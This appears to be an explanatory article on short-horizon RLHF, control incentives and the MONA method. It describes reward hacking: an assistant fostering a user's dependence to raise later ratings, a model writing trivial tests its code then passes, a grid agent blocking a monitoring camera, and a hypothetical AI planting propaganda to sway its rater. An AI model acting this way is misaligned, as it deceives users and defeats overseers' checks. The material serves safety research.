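# Rating Single AI Answers: Protection Against Long-Term Manipulation, and Blindness to Long-Term Interests

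## How single answers are rated, and three ways feedback can be short-sighted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers of chat assistants use it to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions in a way people like. People usually judge one answer at a time, soon after reading it and before anyone knows whether its advice worked or whether a purchase based on it was a good one.

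Researchers disagree about whether this short-sightedness is a defect. Some safety researchers value it because a system that gains nothing from later ratings has no trained motive to manipulate a person over weeks or months. Critics reply that the same feedback cannot be used to distinguish an answer that served the person from one that merely pleased her. The dispute is hard to follow partly because people use "myopic" for several properties of a training method that can occur separately.

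### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Training starts from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the training into three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

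OpenAI used human rankings of answers to train InstructGPT, and used the same methods, with small changes, for ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Anthropic collected comparisons during live conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a worker saw two possible answers at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

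The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Bai and colleagues give the formula that ties these numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88 per cent. Developers fit the reward model by raising the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Fitting depends only on the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero.

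In the last stage, the assistant answers prompts and the reward model scores each answer. A learning algorithm then changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both teams also subtracted a penalty from the score when the assistant moved too far from the starting model, which helps stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model. No person rates the answers at this stage. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used had no human labels, so the assistant learned from the reward model's prediction of what a labeller would have picked.

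The labellers' choices were rough evidence. Labellers on InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. They had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller could misread what a user wanted. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

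RLHF is now only one part of post-training, which covers everything after the initial training on text. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. RLHF remains the main tool for preferences that are hard to specify, such as those about personal advice, where no program can check whether the advice was good.

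### Policy, reward and step

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action a system could take in a given situation. For a chat assistant, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is an answer. A reward is the number assigned to an action, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. A step is the unit that receives one reward, usually one answer in a conversation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also ends a step wherever the environment responds in a way the policy could take into account. Under this definition, an AI agent that runs a program and reads the output before continuing has begun a new step, even if the only reward comes at the end of the job.

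In most reinforcement learning, an action affects the situations that follow, and training takes account of that. A chess program may give up a piece now because the sacrifice leads to a win. The quantity that training tries to maximise is therefore the expected value of a sum over steps:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … , up to the last step T

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards weigh against earlier ones.

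Standard RLHF keeps only the first term. In what Ouyang and colleagues call a bandit environment, the policy answers a random customer prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The next prompt comes from a dataset, so the answer cannot affect it. Many RLHF methods still treat prompts as independent of one another, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026).

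Technical descriptions often give RLHF a discount factor of 1. Lambert explains that this discount applies to the tokens inside a single answer, so that the whole answer counts as one action. A factor of 1 therefore doesn't make the next answer count. If developers model a conversation of several turns as one longer episode, however, the sum does have more than one term.

### An invented example

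The following case is invented, including all its numbers. Maya is in a conflict with her manager, and she asks an assistant for advice once a week for four weeks. At the start she wants to settle the conflict and to be able to handle the next one herself. Each answer is one step. She rates it from 1 to 5 as soon as she has read it, and her ratings serve directly as rewards, with no reward model in between. (Researchers have built systems along these lines: *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) describes training on feedback that users gave during the interaction, with a discount factor of zero.)

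The assistant can reassure Maya that she is in the right, tell her frankly what she is doing wrong, or encourage her to rely on it, for example by suggesting that she never write to her manager without consulting it first.

| Approach | Maya's rating in week 1 | Her rating in each of weeks 2, 3 and 4 | Effect on Maya, judged by what she wanted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 5 | 3 | −1 |
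| Frank advice | 3 | 4 | +2 |
| Fostering reliance | 2 | 5 | −2 |

The last column uses its own scale, where zero means the four weeks left Maya neither better nor worse off. These numbers are not used in training, and neither Maya nor the developers know them when she gives her ratings.

### Three properties behind the word "myopic"

The training horizon, also called the optimization horizon, is the number of future steps whose rewards count when developers train a system to prefer one action over another. If all four of Maya's ratings count towards the choice in week 1, the objective is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄. With a horizon of one step, or with γ set to zero, only r₁ remains. Myopic training is training with a one-step horizon. A system trained this way does not necessarily behave short-sightedly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next token still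 produce coherent paragraphs.

The judgement horizon is how far ahead the rater tries to look when scoring an answer. It is short if she asks only whether the answer is clear and polite, and long if she asks whether the user will be glad of the advice in a year. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers to mark outputs that were "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the outputs. They substituted narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. They used these labels to evaluate the model, and trained the reward model on separate rankings. Some proposals deliberately use far-sighted approval ("non-myopic approval" in the papers), in which the overseer's score for a step includes a prediction of how useful the step will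 prove. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, combines this with myopic training.

Ratings also differ in timing. A rater can give an immediate rating, before anyone knows the results of the answer, or a hindsight rating, after seeing real or simulated results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. An assistant that falsely says two of them do may earn a good rating at the end of the chat, but a customer who rates the same chat after using the television knows the claim was false.

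A short judgement horizon limits the question the rater is trying to answer, whereas an immediate rating limits the evidence she has for answering it. The two are easy to confuse because both leave the future out of the score. A rater who scores an answer immediately but cares about its effects next year has to forecast them.

Older work on training by human scores shows that a program can be trained to maximise only its next score while the person scoring it considers long-term effects. In TAMER, a framework from 2008, a person watches a program act and scores its actions. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) explains that the trainer is supposed to weigh the long-term implications of each action, while the algorithm picks whatever earns the most feedback in one step. If each score equals the action's long-run value, meaning its own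 reward plus the most that the program can expect to obtain afterwards, then choosing the highest-scoring action at every step also gives the best result overall. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) makes this connection and notes that the feedback in TAMER can be read as examples of long-run value.

Whether this arrangement works depends on what the scores contain. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, reported in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, TAMER did poorly when the feedback consisted of plain rewards, while Q-learning, a standard method that counts later rewards, did well. The grid is a toy environment, but one would expect this failure if neither the scores nor the training accounts for anything after the current move. Human scores can reflect later consequences because people have some idea of where an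 action leads, although *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) notes that people reason imperfectly and get tired of giving feedback.

The same kind of rating can also be used with different training horizons. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the original TAMER, which has a discount factor of 0, with a variant called VI-TAMER, which has one close to 1. Both learn from human scores, but the original chooses actions to maximize the immediate score, while VI-TAMER chooses them to maximize the total over time.

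Three variations on Maya's case isolate each kind of short-sightedness (the ratings in the table don't apply here). In the first, she waits a year before rating the first answer in light of everything that followed from it, and the developers use that one rating to train that one answer. Only the training horizon is short, since she took the long view and had seen the results. In the second, she rates each answer a week later, when she knows how the advice went, but the form's only question is whether the next talk with her manager was pleasant. The developers count all four ratings towards the first answer, so only the judgement horizon is short. In the third, she rates each answer on the spot, doing her best to guess how it will look in a year, and the developers again count all four ratings towards the first answer. This version is short-sighted only in that she rates before the results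 are in.

Ordinary RLHF has a one-answer training horizon and uses immediate ratings. Its judgement horizon is harder to determine. Bai and colleagues largely let workers apply their own intuitions about what "helpful" means, so each worker could choose whether to consider an answer's long-term effects.

### The two concerns

Safety researchers worry about what a longer training horizon would reward. Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Single-step reward hacking succeeds within one step, as when an assistant gets a good rating by agreeing with whatever the user already believes. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, which together produce a high total reward that none could produce alone. Fostering Maya's reliance would be a small example, because it gets a poor rating in week 1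 but sets up high ratings in later weeks. If those later ratings count, the system has a control incentive over them, meaning it could raise its training objective by controlling them. People may be unable to recognise such a plan from any single answer, and a sufficiently capable system might find plans that no overseer understands. On this view, a one-step training horizon is a protection because it removes the reward for setting up later ratings, whether or not anyone can detect the attempt.

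Critics worry that the rating misses long-term effects. Liang and colleagues argue that the value of advice often lies in what happens once the person acts on it, so someone who rates an answer immediately is rating her own expectations, which the answer itself can inflate. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, are most concerned with relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a person wants to hear is often not the one that serves her best. They argue that preference labels from a single session often fail to capture outcomes such as reduced regret, better relationships or more accurate beliefs, which can appear days, weeks or longer after the conversation. In the broad sense, a person's long-term interests are how her life and goals fare after the conversation, though people disagree about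 which standard should measure this. Judged by what Maya wanted at the start, the approach with the highest rating in week 1 leaves her worse off.

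## Why a short training horizon removes a motive for long-term manipulation

The safety argument for a one-step training horizon rests on three premises:

- When the objective adds up several ratings, training reinforces an answer that lowers the current rating but raises later ones by more.
- Changing the person who gives the ratings, for instance by making her more dependent on the system, is one way to raise later ratings.
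- When the objective contains only the current rating, an answer's effect on later ratings cannot reinforce it.

If all three hold, training with a one-step horizon does not reward slow manipulation. This is weaker than saying that the system will not manipulate anyone, and much of the disagreement is about how much the weaker claim matters.

### What the horizon changes in the objective

Farquhar and colleagues split the sum of rewards into what an action earns at once and what it makes available later. For an action aₜ in situation sₜ, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

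r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

E stands for the average over the ways events could unfold from there. Myopic training drops the whole bracket.

David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, said on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, that the effect occurs because training no longer passes future rewards back to the current action.

Maya's ratings show where the change matters. Adding them up without a discount gives these totals:

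| Approach | Horizon of 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Frank advice | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Fostering reliance | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 |

Fostering reliance scores three points lower than reassurance in week 1 and two points higher in every later week. Reassurance has the highest total over a one-week horizon, and fostering reliance has the highest total over three weeks or more. Discounting later ratings delays this switch but doesn't necessarily prevent it. When all four ratings are counted, fostering reliance overtakes reassurance if the discount factor γ is above about 0.69.

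Frank advice is the only approach that helps Maya, but it doesn't score highest at any of these horizons. The short horizon avoids the worst outcome for her in the example (−2) but still leads to a mildly bad one (−1).

These sums assume that the assistant can change what Maya will rate highly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models that assumption directly. In one example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob as he is now would score the exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to expose him every time. The paper says an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy changes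 how the person's preferences or beliefs develop, compared with the system doing nothing. It shows that, under weak conditions, an objective that adds up scores in this way always creates such an incentive when the horizon is long enough.

### Control incentives

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find such motives without running the system. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One point in the diagram represents the system's decision, and the others represent either things in the world or utilities, the quantities the objective adds up.

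Their formal definition of a control incentive uses a thought experiment. Take some variable X, such as Maya's reliance on the assistant, and suppose X alone responded as if the system had made a different decision d, while everything else followed from the decision it actually made. Call the resulting utility U(X_d). There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

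In other words, the system's effect on X matters to the objective separately from its other effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, the decision cannot change the utility through X. The diagram can show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

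In Maya's case, the first answer affects her state of mind, which affects both her first rating and her state of mind the following week, and so on to week 4. If all four ratings are utilities, paths run from the first answer through her later states of mind to her later ratings. If only the first rating is a utility, no path runs from her later states of mind to a utility.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the general version as Theorem 3.1. Their reward for an action has two parts, an immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Under MONA, a system choosing an action has a control incentive on the situation the action directly produces and on both parts of that action's reward, but not on later situations or rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has control incentives on the later ones too. The proof applies the path rule to each variable in turn. The same reasoning covers standard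 RLHF, where a single rating replaces the two parts of the reward.

The incentive to sway the current rating therefore remains. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, and a chat assistant can do much of this within a single answer.

The path rule also shows why the timing of the rating matters as well as the training horizon. In the variation where Maya waits a year before rating the first answer, the horizon is one step, but a path runs from the answer through a year of her life to the rating. An assistant that had spent the year making her dependent on it could be rewarded for that in the one score. The protection requires that the score be settled before the action's later effects can reach the person giving it.

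A system can also lack a control incentive over a variable that every optimal policy changes as a side effect, as Everitt and colleagues point out. An assistant that reassures people because reassurance gets high ratings could make them dependent without gaining anything from their dependence. A control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, so it doesn't establish what a system is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes it from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

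### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2014, well before there were chat assistants, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which score actions instead of pursuing outcomes. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Farquhar and colleagues describe the aim of this proposal as similar to that of their far-sighted approval.

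Christiano expected mistakes in this design to do less damage than mistakes in a system's goals. An overseer who rates actions carelessly would probably produce a mediocre agent. A system with a slightly wrong goal would work against its users and have a reason to hide the problem. But the overseer's understanding limits the agent. In chess, it would play the moves that look good to her, even when it could find better ones. Christiano hoped to raise that limit by starting with simple agents and simple overseers and improving both together.

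Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks, so the path rule allows a control incentive on her opinions. For example, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, posts that stir up strong emotions would raise the click rate. Their redesign instead rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the real user's opinions, but it still gains by choosing posts she is likely to want.

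The redesign depends on the predictor's estimate of what the original user would click. If the predictor had learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, the reward would reflect that shift. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. Their method also requires the designer to know the causal relationships in advance, and they acknowledge that causal diagrams struggle with relationships that change over time.

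### An absent reward is not a penalty

Removing the reward for manipulation doesn't necessarily train a system away from it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, note that a behaviour can still occur incidentally without an incentive for it. They also distinguish having no incentive to change someone's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer that a system have no incentive either way, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

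Filan asked Lindner what would happen if the first move of a manipulative plan earned the same rating as an honest move. Myopic training would then favour neither, and the outcome would depend on what the system tended to try first. Lindner replied that he did not expect equal ratings. The first moves of such plans tend to look strange to a person who wants the task done, so she would rate them somewhat lower even without recognising the plan. On this view, a noisy rater is good enough, provided the honest move gets a higher rating on average.

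In the table, Maya's ratings fit Lindner's expectation, because fostering reliance earns only a 2 in week 1. The protection would be weaker against an assistant that could foster reliance pleasantly. If Maya found the advice to check every message with the assistant first attentive and rated it a 5, one-step training would reinforce it as strongly as reassurance.

A system trained on a short horizon could also stumble on a hack by chance. Farquhar and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that myopic optimization rules out any class of multi-step reward hacking, because the first move of a hack may happen to score well on its own. Nor does lengthening the horizon steadily increase the total reward. They construct a decision problem in which a system looking one step ahead happens to take the best path, with a return of 91, while a system looking two steps ahead ends up with −91. Carroll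 and colleagues likewise find that shortening the horizon can create influence incentives that a longer horizon did not have. Farquhar and colleagues still consider stumbling on a hack much less dangerous than searching for one, since long plans that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by accident. This is a judgement about how rare such plans are, which the theorem does not prove.

### Approval rewritten as a long-term reward

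Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, challenged the case for myopic training in 2020. Part of his objection is algebraic. Let M(s, a) be any score that developers use for one-step training, and define a new reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is the highest score any action a′ could earn there. A system that maximises the discounted sum of R over the long term chooses the same actions as one that maximises M one step at a time, so every one-step training scheme has a long-horizon equivalent.

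Maya's first two weeks show why. If γ is 1 and the week 2 rating in her table is the best available after each approach, the new reward for week 1 is 5 − 3 = 2 for reassurance, 3 − 4 = −1 for frank advice and 2 − 5 = −3 for fostering reliance. This shortened example ends at week 2, so that week's rewards are just the ratings, 3, 4 and 5. The totals are 5, 3 and 2, the same as her week 1 ratings, because the new reward deducts in advance whatever the assistant could gain by making Maya easier to please.

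The algebra shows that a long horizon is dangerous only with some rewards. The plain sum of Maya's ratings is one of them, because it lacks the deduction. Developers who moved from one-step training to summed ratings would reward fostering reliance unless they also subtracted the best score available in each next situation, which they would have to know or estimate. Ngo acknowledged that this calculation can be difficult, but he expected a close approximation to be feasible in practice.

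The equivalence also assumes that the system can't interfere with the training process. Ngo accepted that if a system can inflate its scores at certain steps, a long horizon gives it a reason to seek out those steps, while a one-step horizon gives it no systematic reason to do so. He thought a system was very unlikely to stumble on a way to alter its own training code. He took manipulation of human raters more seriously, because a system could start by manipulating them a little, earn slightly more reward, and have the habit reinforced.

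Defenders of myopic training accepted the algebra but questioned its relevance. They argued that someone who has approval scores already knows which actions deserve credit, and that converting the scores into long-term rewards discards this information and makes the system work it out again. Their main argument was that a small error in a reward pursued over many steps can make an extreme plan the highest-scoring one available. Approval errors would have to favour the same bad plan at many successive steps to do comparable harm.

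Ngo answered that they might do just that. An overseer who approves of whatever she expects to produce the most berries would approve of gaining power whenever she expected power to produce berries, and she would score every step on the same basis. The defenders replied that she would see the system trying to take over the world and disapprove. Ngo responded that an overseer who noticed this could also penalise it through an ordinary reward. The two sides broadly agreed that they were divided over whether people can judge an action in any way other than by estimating how good its results will be. If they can't, rewarding approval means rewarding a human's forecast of long-term results.

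Ngo also described how a system could manipulate a rater through her forecasts, in an example that Filan put to Lindner. A system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor scores each paragraph by how well she expects the finished book to sell. The system has planned a book containing propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines how the book will continue, and the imagined propaganda sways her. Ngo argued that this is hard to avoid in any system that is good at long tasks, because forecasts detailed enough for a supervisor to reward a useful plan would usually be detailed enough to expose her to the manipulation.

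That objection applies to far-sighted approval much more than to ordinary ratings of single answers. If Maya rates an answer on how it strikes her now, she does not imagine the next three weeks, so imagined answers cannot influence her. Shortening the judgement horizon reduces this influence, but it also leaves more of the future out of the score.

### Long-term goals from other sources

Ngo also argued that short-horizon training need not produce a system that thinks in the short term. If an overseer scores each action by its true long-run value, a system that plans far ahead will be good at finding high-scoring actions, as it would be under ordinary reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training may therefore favour the same planning ability. Defenders of myopic training in the 2020 discussion generally conceded this, and some said they had never favoured it as a way to produce short-term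 thinking.

Farquhar and colleagues also concede that a model with a developed "character" might pursue multi-step reward hacks that its training never encouraged. In the interview, Filan similarly distinguished bad behaviour that training rewarded from bad behaviour that a model was inclined towards from the start and was never rewarded for. Lindner agreed that MONA mainly addresses the first kind.

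If a chat assistant's RLHF stage used a one-step horizon, its ratings did not reward long-term influence. The model could still have acquired a tendency to seek such influence from its pretraining text or from another training stage with a longer horizon.

### Selection among training runs

Even when every reward in a training run has a one-step horizon, the procedure around the run may have a longer one. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and experience. They tested whether setting the discount factor γ to 0 keeps an incentive hidden.

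Their test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. A myopic learner should therefore defect, so a learner that keeps cooperating is acting on later rewards. Simple learners trained with γ = 0 almost always defected, as intended.

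The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained with γ at 0, yet large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the intervals were short. Learners that cooperated had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so they were already receiving the benefit when their rewards were compared. Selection could therefore favour them even when it was based on the reward from a single step.

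A similar correlation distorted Q-learning's value estimates without selection among runs. With γ at 0, Q-learning kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five experiments. Because it mostly repeated its last move, cooperation usually followed cooperation and earned 0, while defection usually followed defection and earned −½. It therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one. Standard RLHF should avoid this particular error because its prompts are independent, but an assistant that learned continuously from returning users would be more exposed to it.

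Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and affected how often they came back. They built these effects in, so the simulation tested whether selection would strengthen them. With 20 learners and selection every ten steps, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, selection produced larger shifts only when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the effect.

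These systems are very small (the policy in the dilemma has a single parameter), so they show that selection can restore the incentive, but not how often this happens with language models. The same mechanism could also operate in ordinary product development. Suppose a company trains three versions of Maya's assistant with a one-step horizon, and by chance each settles on a different one of the three approaches. If the company keeps the version with the best average rating over the month, it will choose the one that fosters reliance, which averages 4.25, compared with 3.75 for frank advice and 3.5 for reassurance. It will do so even though no training run rewarded that version for a later rating.

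As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves the learners among copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice moves on before the benefit arrives, and the next learner collects it, so the sacrifice no longer helps the first learner when the learners are compared. In the dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners, except in some small populations with very short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent. Context swapping did not work in the news simulation.

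## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

When an AI is trained only on the rating of its current answer, it gets no reward for setting up higher ratings later. It also gets no reward for benefits that come later, unless the rater expects them when scoring the answer. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) combines this short-sighted training with far-sighted approval, so it relies on the rater to foresee those benefits.

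Farquhar and colleagues explain that under MONA, foresight has to come from the overseer's score, not from later rewards. Training therefore favours a long plan only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

### The MONA objective

For an action aₜ in situation sₜ, MONA maximises

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

The immediate reward rᴵ covers what the action achieves right away. The approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps are not part of the sum, so the agent has no control incentive over them, by Theorem 3.1. In practice, an overseer may give a single score that covers both parts.

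The overseer has to judge how promising an action looks without checking how it turned out, because using real results would bring later rewards back into the score. She can otherwise put as much effort into the judgment as she likes, since scoring for training doesn't have to happen at the speed of a live conversation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forecasting exercises, AI evaluators that apply written principles, and even whole research projects. The system could also explain why its action is a good idea, though this gives it more room to win approval with a persuasive but false explanation.

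Maya's case shows how much depends on the overseer. Suppose the immediate reward is Maya's week 1 rating, and an overseer adds her own approval score, using the same scale that measured the effect on Maya (−1 for reassurance, +2 for frank advice and −2 for fostering reliance).

| Approach | Maya's week 1 rating | Total if the overseer foresees the effect on Maya | Total if she foresees nothing | Total if she predicts Maya's later ratings |
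|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Frank advice | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 | 3 + 12 = 15 |
| Fostering reliance | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 | 2 + 15 = 17 |

If the overseer foresees the effect on Maya, training selects frank advice, which it didn't do at any horizon when only Maya's ratings counted. If the overseer foresees nothing, she has no approval to add, so training selects reassurance again. The overseer's foresight can be imperfect, because training selects frank advice whenever her approval of it exceeds her approval of reassurance by more than 2 points, and the true gap is 3.

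An overseer who predicts accurately can also do harm, if she predicts Maya's ratings instead of the benefit to Maya. Her approval then adds the ratings from weeks 2 to 4 back in, so the totals match those of ordinary training over four weeks, and fostering reliance gets the highest total. In his interview with David Lindner, Filan made the general point that MONA does the same thing as ordinary reinforcement learning if the approval equals the long-run value of the ordinary reward.

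### How much of the plan the overseer has to understand

The most cautious overseer would approve an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. This is very safe, but it restricts the system to plans she could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that she will often do better to predict how useful the action will be if the system carries on from there. She can then approve plans she couldn't have devised, because people usually find it easier to evaluate a plan than to invent one.

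Developers could widen the range of acceptable plans further by using a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. But traders have no reason to report how an outcome will come about. If some traders notice that an action sets up a reward hack, they will bet on a high reward, and the overseer will approve the action without knowing why the predicted reward is high.

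Filan thought a single person could make the same mistake. An overseer who doesn't notice that a plan leads to high reward won't rate it higher for that, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. The danger arises when she correctly predicts a good result but can't see the objectionable way the plan will achieve it. For example, an AI system might set up a company with instructions to make a profit. The overseer can check the instructions and expect profits, but she can't work out everything the company will do to earn them.

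Lindner thought one person's judgement was unlikely to combine good prediction with poor understanding in this way, though he agreed that a prediction market could. He described the company case as one where the overseer approves a future outcome in advance, and he acknowledged that his team had no general method for designing approval that avoids this.

### Tests that the system writes for itself

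Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which ordinary training was likely to go wrong in a recognisable way. In each main comparison, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the programming environment, a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to solve a problem stated in ordinary English. It worked in two steps:

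- It wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with the output that a correct program should give. A second language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, with no instruction to check whether they covered the whole problem.
- It wrote a program and earned a score from 0 to 1 according to how many of its own tests the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

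The set-up imitates a developer who can't fully check a system's work and depends on the system for part of the evaluation. It also allows a simple two-step hack where the model writes correct but trivial tests, then writes a program that passes them. In Lindner's example, the problem involves counting something in a list. If every test uses an empty list, for which the right answer is 0, a program that always returns 0 passes them all.

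Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests. Its programs scored well on these tests but badly on a separate set that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers ran each method ten times and confirmed that the model had tried trivial tests under both. Under MONA, the easy score in the second step could not reinforce the choice of tests in the first.

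Filan asked why MONA did not also lead to trivial tests, since they were correct and should have scored as highly as thorough ones. Lindner's main explanation was that the evaluator, although told to check correctness, probably also gave somewhat higher scores to thorough tests. He considered this realistic, in line with his view that the first steps of a hack tend to look strange to a rater. But his team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Both methods used the same evaluator, so the comparison is good evidence that counting later rewards caused the hack, but weaker evidence that MONA would produce good tests with an evaluator that scored only correctness.

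The model's developers had already tuned it heavily for programming, so the researchers also had to make it worse before they could train it. They told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, and they believe these instructions affected what it tried during training.

A one-step hack also remained possible. In its second step, the model sometimes wrote a program with a separate rule for each test case, which returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Because long code was penalised, this did not increase the model's overall reward. Lindner noted that the behaviour was more common under ordinary training, but said MONA was not meant to fix it.

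In a second environment, a language model assessed invented loan applications. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, even though nationality predicted which decision would be rewarded. After ordinary training, the model's decisions depended on nationality despite a monitor, whereas MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

These environments show what can happen when the reward is known to be faulty. They give little evidence of how much MONA would reduce performance on tasks where the reward is mostly right. Lindner acknowledged that nobody would build a real coding assistant this way. His team had started with more realistic settings, but at the time it was hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models, with or without MONA.

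### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box enter it. If the agent blocks the camera first, the episode continues and it can push in both boxes. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. Episodes are limited to 50 moves, so the penalties for moving total at most half a point, and the hack always earns more than doing the task properly.

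Because the grid is simple, Farquhar and colleagues could compute the agent's best behaviour for many horizons. They based the approval on an agent that already did the task as intended, scoring each action by its long-run value to that agent. With this accurate approval, a one-step horizon led to the intended behaviour, but the agent became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew.

They then added random errors to the approval to represent an overseer with poorer foresight. With a one-step horizon, the agent now did the task less reliably. A longer horizon compensated for the errors, presumably because the agent could rely more on the real reward for pushing in a box. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for good performance but too short for hacking.

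That result is encouraging, but finding the right horizon was easy on a grid where the researchers already knew what the hack looked like. Developers who can't recognise a hack would struggle to tell whether a longer horizon had improved their system or taught it to cheat.

### Horizons between one step and the whole task

A number M sets how far the horizon extends in these intermediate cases. At step t, the agent maximises

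E[rᴵ(t) + γrᴵ(t+1) + … + γᴹrᴵ(t+M) + rᴬ(t+M+1)]

Here rᴵ(t) is the immediate reward at step t, and rᴬ(t+M+1) is the approval for the first action after the counted rewards end. The cut-off leaves out all rewards beyond a fixed point, which a discount factor alone does not do.

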